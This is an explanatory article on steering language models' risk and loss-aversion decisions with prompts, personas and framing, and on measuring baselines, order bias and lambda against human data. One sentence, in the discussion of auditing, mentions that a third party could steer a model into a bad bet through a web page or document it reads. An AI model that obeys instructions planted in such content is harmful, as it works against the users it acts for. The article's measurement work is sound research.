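# Steering a language model's decisions with prompts and examples, and checking the result against human decisions

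## What it means to steer a model's decisions

Steering a language model's decisions means changing what it chooses by changing the text it receives, without changing the model itself. Suppose a researcher asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, whether it accepts or rejects a bet on a fair coin toss that wins $6 on tails and loses $5 on heads. Above the question, the researcher puts an instruction such as this one from *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025): "You are role-playing as a cautious, risk-averse investor planning for retirement." The researcher then repeats the question, this time telling the model to play someone who welcomes high risk for the chance of a large return. If the model rejects the bet the first time and accepts it the second, the instruction may have changed the decision, or the difference may be due to chance. Repeating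 each version many times will usually show which.

A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 pays 50 cents on average, so a model that only calculated the average would accept it. Many people refuse it because losing $5 bothers them more than winning $6 pleases them. These two considerations nearly balance, so the decision is easy to push either way. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented reports of how other people had bet, and its decisions changed most on this toss.

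A decision tendency is a consistent pattern in a model's choices on a class of tasks, such as turning down bets that most people take. These tendencies matter because people now let models act for them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent serves its users best when its attitude to risk fits their goals, and badly when it is too timid or too reckless.

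### Where an answer comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. The model splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of computation, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. In the coin toss, for example, the model might give "accept" a 70% probability and "reject" 30%, and its one-word reply is a single draw from those probabilities.

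Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers read them directly. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, offered Google's 2024 model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct pairs of gambles labelled A and B, took the probabilities of the two letters and rescaled them to add up to one. These probabilities show how strongly a model favours an option. A model that gives the risky option 55% and one that gives it 99% will often return the same answer, but a much smaller shift in probability would change the first model's answer. Researchers who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The share of runs in which the model picks an option is called the choice rate. With a hundred runs, a true rate of 70% will usually be measured as between 61% and 79%.

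Counting is also the practical method for models that write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final word depends on that reasoning, which can differ from run to run. Several leading models of 2026 do not let users switch the reasoning off.

Temperature is a setting that governs how varied the sampled answers are. The model divides every score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

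$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With only two possible answers, sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. A model that accepts the toss 70% of the time at temperature 1 would accept it about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100%. Temperature never changes which answer is more likely, so it is a poor tool for steering.

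The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, and it usually has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, normally from whoever built the application. The user prompt holds the case at hand. Researchers often put the steering text in the system prompt and the coin toss in the user prompt, so they can change the instruction without changing the task. Two prompts that differ only in the direction they push the model form an opposed pair. The baseline is the model's behaviour with no steering text, and researchers need it to tell whether the cautious prompt, the bold prompt, or both changed the behaviour.

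The two ways to steer a model are instructions and few-shot examples, which are worked cases shown before the case it has to decide. For example, the prompt might show three earlier tosses, each followed by the answer "reject". The model picks up the pattern from the text alone, and its weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training) do not change, so the effect ends when the examples are removed from the prompt. Fan and colleagues used six such examples for every task in their experiments.

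Here, "steering" means influencing a model's decisions through the prompt, though some authors use the word for any intervention on a model's behaviour. Retraining changes the weights, so every later user gets the changed model. Altering internal activations means increasing or reducing numbers inside the model as it runs, which requires access that most companies do not give. A prompt needs no such access and takes a minute to write, but it is less precise. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) found that instructing Gemma-2-9B to be more risk-averse also activated many concepts unrelated to risk.

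### Six coin tosses

The lose-$5 toss is one of six tosses that serve as the running example. Each toss wins $6 on tails and loses $2, $3, $4, $5, $6 or $7 on heads, depending on the toss. For each one, the model must either accept and play, or reject and get nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih told their models that they could not stay neutral.

Gächter et al. (2021), in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, offered 360 customers of a German car manufacturer the same six tosses, in euros, and paid them according to one toss drawn at random. Of the customers, 326 answered consistently, meaning that once they had turned down a toss, they turned down every worse one. Adding up the groups in that sample gives the share who accepted each toss.

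| Loss on heads (win is always 6) | Average result of playing | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | 98% |
| 3 | +1.50 | 89% |
| 4 | +1.00 | 73% |
| 5 | +0.50 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 29% |
| 7 | −0.50 | 17% |

The right-hand column is a human decision distribution, meaning the shares of a defined group of people who chose each option on the same task. The table includes it because the task has no answer key. A person who minds losses a third more than gains makes no arithmetic error in refusing the lose-5 toss, and it is hard to see what fact would correct them. The loss aversion coefficient, lambda, measures that extra weight, and estimating it is part of measuring a model before steering. The same goes for the 17% who played a toss that loses money on average, perhaps because they enjoy a bet. Yechiam and Tarabeih lean toward judging answers by average result, which would mark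 more than half of these people wrong on the lose-5 toss, and they call it a bias to weigh a small loss more heavily than an equal gain.

The distribution shows where people agree and where they split. A model that rejects the lose-2 toss disagrees with nearly everyone, while one that rejects the lose-5 toss agrees with about half the sample. Neither result makes the model right or wrong, but the first is a reason to check the prompt.

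The human percentages are a limited benchmark. They come from German-speaking car buyers who played for small sums of real money, whereas a model has no money at stake. Within the sample, older and wealthier people were more loss-averse, so a group of students could well produce different percentages. Anyone who claims that a model "decides like people" should therefore specify which people.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

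Suppose a model gets the lose-5 toss a hundred times with the same prompt and accepts it 47 times, exactly matching the human rate. This match doesn't show that the model reproduces the differences between people. All the runs share the same weights and prompt, so they are draws from a single probability, and another thousand would only estimate that probability more precisely. In the human sample, the 47% comes from people with different cutoffs, some of whom stop accepting at a loss of 3 and some of whom never stop.

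The difference appears when all six tosses are considered together. Suppose a model decides each toss in a separate conversation and accepts it at exactly the human rate in the table. Multiplying the six rates shows that it would accept all six tosses 1.4% of the time, whereas 16.6% of the people did. It would also contradict itself in a little under half of its sets, for instance by refusing to risk 3 and then agreeing to risk 4. Only 9% of the 360 people contradicted themselves.

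More often, researchers have the opposite problem, and the runs hardly differ. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people to rate from 1 to 5 how able someone is, given sentences containing the word "even" or "only". They gave the same sentences to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, running each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. For the "only" sentences, people's average rating was 4.31, while the model answered 5 every time. Its ratings leaned the same way as people's but had almost none of their spread, a pattern called under-dispersion.

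Raising the temperature did not help. Brousse and Radpour tried settings from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, and the answers did not change. The formula above explains why. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so an answer favored a million to one is still favored a thousand to one. A higher temperature can make answers more varied when the model's preference is already weak, but it cannot add opinions that the model does not have.

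Newer models still lack this variety. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a gamble paying 20 tokens or nothing and a range of sure payments, 50 times each, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. Across runs, the standard deviation of that switching point was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 varied more, at 0.31, but this is still small compared with the gamble's average payoff of 10 tokens. They attribute this consistency to recent models increasingly just calculating the expected value, which gives the same result every time.

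Researchers still commonly treat each run as a participant, as Yechiam and Tarabeih did with a hundred sessions per condition. This does little harm when the question is whether a given prompt changed a given model's decisions, since the runs are repeated measurements of the same model and prompt. But researchers cannot tell from these runs whether another wording of the same instruction would also have worked, or how a population would split. To approximate a population with one model, they have to give different runs different prompts, in proportions chosen to match human data.

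### What the steering is for

If an unsteered model accepts the lose-5 toss in all of its hundred runs, it is a poor simulation of car buyers, about half of whom refused. The same behaviour is exactly right for an investor who wants the best average return, but a retiree who wants caution would need to steer the model. An auditor could not draw a conclusion until they had tried a second wording. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whether a model has to resemble people depends on the claim being made. Claims about people need evidence that the model matches them, but a departure from human behaviour is as informative as a match when the claim is about the AI itself.

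Imitating a population is the most demanding of these aims, because the model's answers must match the population's average and spread, and preferably the correlations between answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) checks whether simulated answers rank the participants correctly, reproduce the distribution of responses, and recover the correlation between two variables. Success on one task is weak evidence, because with enough attempts somebody will find a prompt that fits. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" could reproduce human offers out of $20 almost perfectly, but it makes no sense when the sum is $5. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" could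 work for both sums. Telling the two instructions apart requires a held-out task, one that played no part in choosing the prompt.

When the aim is to make a model follow a chosen priority, its decisions no longer need to vary as much as people's do. A user who asks for caution wants it every time, so under-dispersion is desirable. Steering succeeds if decisions move from the baseline in the intended direction, by about the intended amount. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models system prompts at seven levels, from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and none were from the current generation. In eleven of the twelve, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the risk aversion in the answers was 0.90 or higher. In the other, a version of Qwen 3-4B, it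 was 0.41, and stronger prompts did not reliably produce stronger effects. A high correlation shows that a model's risk aversion rose and fell with the instructions, but its decisions may still have fallen well short of the level the user wanted, or gone well past it.

Steering a model toward a priority also shouldn't change decisions that the priority has no bearing on. Chen and colleagues offered Gemma-2-9B two projects with identical risk, one of them worth more. Caution gives no reason to prefer the less valuable project, but the model eventually chose it as they strengthened the instruction to be risk-averse. That prompt would have passed a test made up only of coin-toss bets where the cautious answer is "reject".

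An auditor measures how easily a model's decisions move, and often counts movement as a fault. "50% chance of 20 Tokens" and "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens" describe the same gamble, so a model with a settled attitude to risk should treat them alike. Mikaelson and colleagues tried 37 such rewordings on four 2026 models. After they excluded the fifth of the wordings that strayed furthest, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's moved by 0.004 tokens and Claude Opus 5's by 0.86. An auditor may also want to know how a model responds when someone other than the user deliberately tries to change its decisions through a web page or document it reads while working. A model that follows every instruction about risk to the letter suits the retiree, but it is also the model that a stranger could most easily steer into a bad bet this way.

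## Measuring the model before steering it

A baseline is useful only if the researcher knows how much it varies for reasons other than steering, such as the order of the options or chance.

### Designing a baseline

The researcher starts by writing the same task in several ways. The coin toss might have ten wordings with identical odds and amounts, such as "win $6 on tails, lose $5 on heads" and "a fair coin decides whether you gain $6 or pay $5". A tendency that appears with only one of the ten is an effect of that wording.

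The researcher next rearranges the options, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A wherever it appears. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that traced the habit to the letters rather than their positions. To tell the two apart, the researcher varies order and letter independently, so that "accept" comes first or second and is labelled A or B, which gives four arrangements. Ten wordings, four arrangements and six tosses make 240 prompts. Running each prompt five times, always in a fresh conversation, produces 1,200 answers, or 200 per toss.

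Some of those answers will be unusable. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o to choose between a lottery and a sure payment, it picked neither in 3.5% of cases. They scored these cases as halfway between the two options and got the same findings when they left them out. Qwen 2.5-72B, the other 2024 model they tested, often wrote at length without reaching a decision, so they added an instruction to give only the final answer. An instruction like that has to be in both the baseline and the steered prompts.

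Refusals can distort a choice rate even when they are few. Suppose 100 runs give 60 acceptances, 25 rejections and 15 refusals. The acceptance rate among the usable answers is 71%, but if the model had answered every time, it could have been anything from 60% to 75%. If a cautious prompt then doubles the refusals, the rate can shift with no change in the model's attitude to risk. Researchers who read probabilities directly face the same problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option letters. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to one hides that quarter.

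It is safest to decide what counts as a readable answer before the first run. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) accepts only a complete response in the requested format that exactly matches a permitted option. Careless parsing can create a false finding. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) report a parsing fault that made a model look undecided when it wasn't.

Finally, the researcher runs the whole baseline again. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between two texts. It reports that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, chose the first-listed text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same condition on the same day. Anyone who had added a steering prompt between those runs could have credited it with a shift of 38 percentage points. A steering effect doesn't deserve much attention unless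 it is clearly larger than the gap between two baseline runs. It also helps to save the exact model version, the date and the settings the provider actually applied. *Labels, Sources and Routes* requested a temperature of 0 in some of its tests but has no record of the settings used for each response.

### The error in a hundred runs

If a model's true choice rate is *p* and a researcher runs the prompt *n* times, the standard error of the measured rate is

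$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true rate of 50% and 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and about 95% of such measurements fall within 10 points of the truth. The error shrinks towards the ends of the scale, to 3 points at a true rate of 90%, but some uncertainty remains even there. A model that accepts a toss in none of 100 runs could still have a true rate of 3%.

Comparing two rates is harder, because both contain error. With 100 runs each and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so a prompt that appears to lower acceptance from 50% to 40% may have had no effect. Quadrupling the runs halves the standard error. Won and colleagues used 40 runs per question, which gave each rate a margin of error of about 16 points.

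The formula covers only the random variation in responses to a single prompt. If the true acceptance rates of the ten wordings have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of nearly 5 points as an estimate for wordings in general, however many times the researcher runs each one. Past a certain point, spending money on new wordings would improve the estimate more than spending it on repeats.

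### Correcting for order and labels

The order in which options are shown can have almost no effect on a model's choices, or it can decide most of them. In *PerSo* (2026), fifteen models judged pairs of persuaders shown in random order. Twelve chose the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Order mattered much more for the older models in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, where it decided the answer on 8% to 84% of items across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. The favoured position was sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so researchers can't apply a standard correction for first-option bias.

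Buchanan and Foster corrected for order by showing every pair of options twice, with the options swapped the second time. They took the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, in each version and halved the difference:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

Suppose a model leans towards accepting a toss by 0.4 in log-odds and favours option A by 1.2. When "accept" is option A, the two add up to 1.6, and the model accepts 83% of the time. When "reject" is option A, the log-odds of rejecting are 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the model accepts 31% of the time. Half the difference between 1.6 and 0.8 is 0.4, the original lean, which is equivalent to an acceptance rate of 60%. Averaging 83% and 31% gives 57%, which is close enough here, but the error grows as the preference for option A gets stronger.

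The correction assumes that the push towards A is equally strong in both versions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) separates a preference for answering "no", a preference for the second-listed option, and a pull towards whichever option contains a term the question has just named. Swapping the order addresses only the preference for a position. A researcher would also have to ask "Would you turn this toss down?" in half of the runs to detect a preference for "no".

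Zhao and colleagues proposed an older method, contextual calibration, for GPT-3 in 2021. They replaced the case with a placeholder such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each answer. For real cases, they divided each answer's probability by its placeholder probability, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 70% when the prompt contains no toss and 80% when it contains a real one, the corrected probability is about 63%. The method requires access to probabilities and assumes that the model's bias is as strong on a real question as on an empty one.

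### From coin tosses to lambda

Models are often easier to compare on a single number, the loss aversion coefficient lambda (λ), than on choice rates for six tosses. Lambda comes from the point at which a model stops accepting. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, a toss that wins 6 and loses *L* is balanced when 6 = λ*L*, so λ is 6/*L* at that point.

The tosses locate that point only to the nearest dollar. A model that accepts a loss of $4 has a lambda of at most 6/4 = 1.5. If it refuses a loss of $5, its lambda is at least 6/5 = 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the average of the two limits:

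$$\lambda = \frac{6/5 + 6/4}{2} = 1.35$$

The same calculation gives a value for every stopping point, and the earlier figures for the German car buyers show how many stopped at each.

| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss refused | Lambda | Car buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | at least 3 | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 9% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 16% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.10 | 18% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.93 | 12% |
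| 7 | none | at most 0.86 | 17% |

The median car buyer has a lambda of 1.35. GPT-4o, with no research findings in its prompt, averaged 1.09 over 100 runs, roughly the score of a model that always accepts the lose-5 toss and always refuses the lose-6 one. Whether GPT-4o is less loss-averse than people depends on which human estimate is used. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses with human averages of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and Yechiam is an author of the one with the lowest average.

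The formula can give a contradictory run the same value as a consistent one. A run that refuses to risk $3 and then agrees to risk $4 gets (6/3 + 6/4)/2 = 1.75, as does a run that accepts $3 and refuses $4. Researchers should therefore count contradictory runs separately before averaging.

### What a fitted curve adds and assumes

The stopping-point method ignores how firmly a model decides. Suppose a model accepts the lose-4 toss 90% of the time, the lose-5 toss 60% and the lose-6 toss 20%. Its odds of accepting are 9, 1.5 and 0.25, so each extra dollar of loss divides them by 6. A curve that fits this pattern is

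$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(6 - \lambda L)}}$$

The curve crosses 50% at a loss of about $5.23, so lambda is 6/5.23, or about 1.15. The other parameter, kappa, measures how sharply the choice rate responds to the stakes, and here it is about 1.56. A model with the same lambda and a kappa near zero would have the same attitude to losses, but it would choose almost at random, with a rate near 50% on every toss.

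A fitted curve can also separate a habit, such as favouring one colour, from an attitude to risk, whereas a plain count of choices would mix the two. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people bet on whether a coin lay under a red or a blue box. They fitted four parameters to the bets: a bias towards red, a distortion of probabilities, risk aversion and consistency. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, had a strong bias towards red and was also more risk-averse than the people.

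Fitting a curve to a model's choices requires assumptions about the curve's shape. Most researchers use some version of prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choice under risk, in which a gain of *x* has value *x*<sup>α</sup> and a loss of the same size has value −λ*x*<sup>β</sup>. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits these parameters to choices over 56 gambles. Its human benchmarks, from 1992, are 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents. An exponent below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

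The value of lambda depends on those exponents. Take a model that is indifferent to a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5. With both exponents at 1, its lambda is 1.2. If α is 0.8 and β is 1, the same behaviour gives a lambda of 0.84, which would describe a model that gives more weight to gains than losses. Writing the amounts in cents, with the same exponents, changes lambda to 0.33. Lambdas from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same curve. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which allows separate exponents for gains and losses, reports lambdas from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick. It estimates them from gambles that mix gains and losses, because lambda can't be identified from gambles with only gains or only losses. When every outcome is a loss, lambda multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

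Loss aversion is also easy to confuse with risk aversion, since a model that simply dislikes uncertainty will refuse the lose-5 toss too. Buchanan and Foster measured risk aversion separately by offering twelve models hypothetical investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ in percent. They assumed that the value of an investment is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

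Here β is the risk-aversion parameter (a different β from the one in prospect theory). It is positive for a model that avoids risk and zero for one that chooses only by expected return. β was positive for all twelve models, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.007.

For example, if one investment returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, the formula makes them equally good when β is 4/905, or about 0.0044. Qwen 3 8B should therefore lean towards the riskier investment and GPT-4o towards the safer one. But the formula fits some models much better than others. Among the five commercial models, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1 ranged from 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the estimates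 may not apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

A curve can usually be fitted to a model's answers even if the model has not understood the task. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the fits for several models without reasoning implied that larger losses made a bet more attractive, which is a sign of confusion rather than a real preference. Qwen3 models that reasoned first had a lambda near 1. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) ran a competence test before fitting anything, checking that each model switched consistently from the gamble to the sure payment as the payment rose. Of the nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. The equivalent check for the coin tosses is that the model accepts fewer bets as the loss grows.

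### What unsteered models chose

The broadest set of baselines comes from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to loss and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They classed each answer as rational by the standards of economic theory, human-like (irrational, but the usual answer among people), or other. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results describe that generation.

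In one question, the model can accept or reject a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. Rejecting it implies a lambda above 1.1. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted, which is the rational answer, in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus accepted in 34 runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 12, and their other answers were human-like.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
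|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Within each family, larger and newer models tended to be more rational about beliefs and less rational about preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more like people's. I would not assume that trend holds for current models, because the 2026 models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested mostly calculated the expected value.

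Sorting answers into the three groups also involves some judgement calls. In one question, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In a matching question, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are identical, so a consistent chooser should treat the two alike. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count a model as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. They would put a model that gambled both times under "other", although it would be equally consistent.

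In 18 of the 24 pairings of these four models with a preference question, all 100 answers fell into the same group. Sampling error is tiny in these cases, and the last ninety runs add little information. The main analysis uses one prompt per question, and the questions are famous, so some human-like answers may be repeated from textbooks. Li and colleagues reworded their tests and changed the payoffs for this reason.

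### Does the tendency carry over to other tasks?

A stable tendency should appear across very different tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and dividing money among investments. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. Recording both lets them distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that rates it accurately but goes ahead anyway.

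The researchers first gave each model the same situations 30 times, with three levels of danger per task. Among answers with similar danger ratings, they calculated how often the model made its most common decision. Averaged over the tasks, this was 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.3% for Qwen3-Max, 95.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, 88.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 87.7% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for Grok 4. Danger ratings could vary widely even when a model's decisions were consistent. For example, Qwen3-Max's ratings for the same drone flight had a standard deviation of about half their average.

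They then ran 100 varied situations per task and fitted a curve linking perceived danger to the decision. They measured risk attitude as the area under this curve between danger levels 1 and 5, which is larger for bolder models. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money.

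Sun and colleagues dropped Grok 4 only after seeing this, which is usually a reason for suspicion. But if the orderings were random, the chance that five models would line up perfectly across three tasks is 1 in 14,400, and the freedom to drop any one of six raises it to at most 1 in 2,400, so luck is a poor explanation. However, only a model's rank among other models carried over between tasks. The level of danger at which each model became cautious varied from task to task, and so did how sharply it reacted to rising danger. Knowing that a model takes more risks with money than other models do helps a researcher choose between them, but the researcher still needs a baseline on the task they intend to steer.

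Buchanan and Foster found a similar split within a single task, where the models' order of preference was more stable than its strength. In pairwise comparisons of three investments, the models' rankings were almost always consistent, with scores from 0.86 to 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But adding a third option that was worse than the original two often changed how strongly a model favoured one of them, though it should not have mattered.

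### The objection to forced choices

Some researchers doubt that a forced choice between two options measures a preference. A model that has to reply with one letter will produce a letter, whether or not anything in the question favours it. Won and colleagues show that swapping the options, which is meant to solve this problem, can conceal it instead. They compare such a model to a student who marks the first option on every exam without reading the questions. An examiner who swaps the options on half of the papers will score this student at exactly 50% and may conclude that the student sees merit in both sides.

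They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, 40 times each, swapping the order of the options in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" all 40 times, so it chose each side 50% of the time, as an undecided model would on average. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and chose the same side 93% of the time. On all 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders, and Opus 4.8 did so on 11. An indifferent model would do this on about six by chance.

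The simplest remedy is to report, next to every averaged choice rate, how often the model picks the same letter after the options are swapped. Another is to let the model reason. With reasoning switched on, the share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 61% to 22% for Opus 4.8, although part of the drop for Opus came from moving it from a subscription app to the plain API. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier answers reflected the option's letter, not that the answers given with reasoning are the models' true values.

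Graded tasks allow a further check. Averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always replies "B" will accept 50% of the lose-2 tosses and 50% of the lose-7 tosses. If acceptance falls steadily as the loss grows, the model is responding to the stakes, whatever other habits it has. The 18 dilemmas had no such scale, so they did not allow this check.

The habit of choosing by position or letter seems to matter most when the options are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster offered their models pairs of identical investments, and most of the models chose almost entirely by position. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it after the correction for order. The habit is therefore less of a concern for the lose-2 toss than for the lose-5 toss, which is close to a tie and is also where a steering prompt is most likely to work. On the lose-5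 toss, a prompt that only stops a model favouring the letter B could be mistaken for one that changes its attitude to risk.

Another, practical reply is that many applications force a choice too. A model that approves or declines a payment picks from a short list, and if the list always comes in the same order, the model's habit of favoring a position is part of how the system decides. The researcher should then measure the baseline with the application's own list and order, and swap the order to find out how much of the result comes from order alone.

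## Steering with instructions and framing

After measuring a baseline, a researcher can add text to the prompt and see how far the model's choices move. The added text can be an order, a description of someone for the model to imitate, or a request for the answer a person would give. The researcher can also reword the task without changing the instructions. All of these can change the model's decisions, but often by much more than the researcher intended, and a more explicit request doesn't always bring the model closer to the target.

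### What each kind of text does

A direct instruction such as "be risk-averse" relies on the model's training to follow requests. It doesn't specify how risk-averse to be, so the model has to guess whether to refuse only the worst of the six coin tosses or all of them.

A character description, which researchers also call a persona or a behavioural profile, relies on what the model has learned from text by and about people like that character. It can convey a degree of caution that is hard to specify in an instruction. But the character also comes with other traits, any of which could affect the answer.

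When asked to answer as a human participant, a model draws on what it has learned about how people respond in studies. That probably includes textbook accounts of famous experiments, which tend to describe the typical bias and leave out the people who didn't show it.

Framing changes how the prompt describes the options without telling the model what to choose. Suppose the model starts with $5. "You can gain $6 or lose $5" and "you can end up with $11 or with nothing" describe the same coin toss, but only the first mentions a loss. Defaults work similarly. The prompt presents one option as already in place, and the model can keep it or switch.

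Here is an opposed pair for each kind of text that allows one.

| Kind of text | Pushes towards rejecting the toss | Pushes towards accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | "Give more weight to what you could lose than to what you could win." | "Give more weight to what you could win than to what you could lose." |
| Character | "You are an investor who would rather miss a gain than suffer a loss." | "You are an investor who would rather suffer a loss than miss a gain." |
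| Preset default | "Your current choice is to stay out. You may keep it or change it." | "Your current choice is to play. You may keep it or change it." |

The two prompts in each row use almost the same words, so length and topic can't explain a difference in their results. Published pairs are often less closely matched. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, one cautious prompt describes a retiree on a fixed income and one aggressive prompt describes a trader from the WallStreetBets forum, so age, occupation and tone change along with the attitude to risk.

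The instruction "Answer as a person would" has no opposite, because "answer as a machine would" changes who is answering without specifying a level of caution. The two descriptions of the $5 toss aren't opposites either. Neither contains an instruction to accept more often, so only a test can show whether each one raises or lowers acceptance, though a researcher might expect the version without the word "lose" to raise it.

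### Investor profiles

In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) wrote six investor profiles and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. One profile described an analytical investor who decides by expected value, and another described one who wants to protect capital and finds losses particularly painful. The other four covered overconfidence, trust in the crowd, a weakness for companies with a good story, and a belief that trends last. Each model took each of eight tests 100 times per profile.

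The loss aversion test used 50-50 bets with a possible loss of $100 and varying gains. Switching from the rational profile to the loss-averse one raised lambda from 1.12 to 3.00 for GPT-4o mini, from 1.18 to 2.85 for GPT-4o, from 1.46 to 2.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 1.90 to 2.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Yee and Koh's baseline, the rational profile, is itself a steering prompt, so lambda could be higher or lower without it. For GPT-4o the difference is probably small, since Yechiam and Tarabeih measured a lambda of 1.09 without any profile, though with different bets. Yee and Koh also didn't test a profile of someone who gives losses little weight, so their experiment shows how far a prompt can raise lambda but not how far one can lower it.

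The steered values are high compared with the German car buyers' median lambda of 1.35. On the six coin tosses, a model with a lambda of 3.00 would be indifferent at a loss of $2, and one with a lambda of 2.10 at a loss of $2.86. If the ratios carried over to these smaller bets, all four models would refuse every toss from lose-3 onwards, as only 11% of the car buyers did. Judged by the car buyers' median, the models were already in the human range before the profile was applied. Yee and Koh compare their results with an older human estimate of 2.25, which makes the profile look like a correction towards human behaviour.

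The other tests gave mixed results.

| Tendency | What the number measures | Rational profile | Biased profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Lambda | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Herding | How often the model follows the crowd against its own information | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Extrapolation | Weight of recent returns in a forecast | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Taste for long shots | How often it picks the lottery-like asset | 12% | 30% | 35% |
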